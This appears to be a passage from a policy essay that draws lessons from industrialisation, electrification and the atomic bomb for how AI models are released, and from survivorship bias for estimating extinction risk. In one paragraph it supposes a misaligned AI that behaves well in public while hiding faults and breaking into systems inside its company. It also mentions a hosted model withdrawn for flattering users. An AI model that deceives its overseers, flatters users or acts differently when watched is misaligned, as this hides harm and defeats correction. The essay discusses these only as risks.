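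British workers won many reforms by organising while employers needed their labour. If AI makes most labour unnecessary, workers will have less bargaining power, so they need to learn what is coming before then. This strengthens the case for letting the public see powerful AI early. But releasing the models may also bring the job losses forward. Developers could instead disclose what the models can do, which would give the same warning without putting anyone out of work, provided that people believed it.

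**Systems that act on their own.** Past technologies provide almost no evidence about machines that pursue their own aims. Faulty looms and badly wired factories were dangerous, but they couldn't deliberately hide their faults or break into other systems, and an atomic bomb does nothing until someone sets it off. A misaligned AI model could behave well in public use and still do harm inside the company. This weakens both the argument that AI developers can learn from public use, as electrical engineers did, and the argument for secrecy. The best precedent for this problem is Teller's calculation that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, which independent reviewers had to check before the first test.

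**Ease of copying.** Samuel Slater needed years of training and a team of local craftsmen to reproduce British spinning machines in America, but a person who obtains an AI model's weights can copy them perfectly in hours. This weakens the case for publishing weights more than the case for hosted release, which doesn't give rivals the weights. Running many copies still takes a lot of computing power, so governments would have some equipment to monitor, although far less equipment than a uranium plant requires.

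A hosted model is easier to withdraw than almost any earlier technology. OpenAI replaced a version of GPT-4o that flattered users everywhere in about a day, while a manufacturer that had sold thousands of faulty machines would have had to find each one. This strengthens the case for gradual hosted release, as long as the damage the model has already done can also be reversed. But withdrawing a model becomes harder as hospitals, banks and governments come to depend on it.

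Outsiders can't observe how an AI company uses its internal models as easily as doctors could observe child labor by visiting a cotton mill. This strengthens the case for gradual release, and also for disclosure and outside inspection, which would show more of what happens inside the company than release alone would.

### We can study only the transitions we survived

History is also a limited guide to the risk of extinction, because if an earlier technology had killed everyone, nobody would be here to study it. Anyone studying the past will find that humanity has survived every technological change so far, whether the risks were tiny or large.

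Suppose that 1,000 civilisations each go through three dangerous transitions. If every transition has a 10% chance of causing extinction, about 729 civilisations will survive all three. If the chance is 0.1%, about 997 will survive. The survivors have the same history in both cases, even though one risk is a hundred times the other.

Survival might still be some evidence that the risk is low. Someone who lives through several rounds of Russian roulette has reason to suspect that the gun is empty, though philosophers disagree about how far people should reason this way about their own existence. Even if they should, three survivals are only about 1.4 times as likely at the lower risk as at the higher one. Few technologies have also given humanity a real chance to destroy itself. Power looms and electric motors did not, so surviving them is no evidence of how well people handle a technology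 that does.

The selection problem is much smaller for harms that people can survive. Historians can study ruined weavers, burned factories and Hiroshima because survivors recorded them. They can also study dangerous mistakes that stopped short of catastrophe. In 1954, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release the energy of 5 million tons of TNT. The explosion was three times as large because one form of lithium in the bomb, which they had assumed would contribute nothing, contributed more energy than the form they were relying on.

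Ord uses the Castle Bravo error to question the confidence of the 1942 group. He argues that when a mistake could end the world, people should demand less than a 1% chance of a major error in the calculation. Yet the Castle Bravo scientists made a major error even though they had studied the problem for longer and knew more about such reactions. The two calculations were different, so one mistake doesn't give the error rate for the other. But it is better evidence about that rate than the fact that the first atomic test did not ignite the air. Similarly, records of failed safeguards and wrong predictions about new AI models are more useful than the fact that no model has yet caused a global catastrophe.

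### Which inferences hold

The history of industrialisation is reasonable evidence that public knowledge of a harm does not ensure a quick remedy. The same seems likely to hold for AI, because remedies were delayed for ordinary reasons, such as legislators listening to the people who profited. A company that defends gradual release as a way to give society time should therefore be able to say who will use that time and what power they will have to act.

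It is also reasonable to expect most organisations to take years to get the full benefit of AI, as they did with electricity. That expectation depends on people having to redesign how work is done, and would fail if AI systems could do this themselves.

The history of the atomic bomb suggests that secrecy can fail against a determined rival and still keep legislators, the public and independent experts from checking a project. This inference rests on one wartime case, but it does not rely on anything specific to nuclear physics. It would be wrong to conclude that openness would have been safer for the bomb, or that companies should publish their models' weights, since some of what the Americans kept secret might have helped Germany.

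Past technological change does not support two popular inferences about AI. Industrialisation does not show that gradual release is safer than secret development, because nobody tried industrialising in secret. Humanity's survival so far does not show that it will survive AI, because no earlier machine could choose its own actions, and because nobody would be left to record humanity's extinction.
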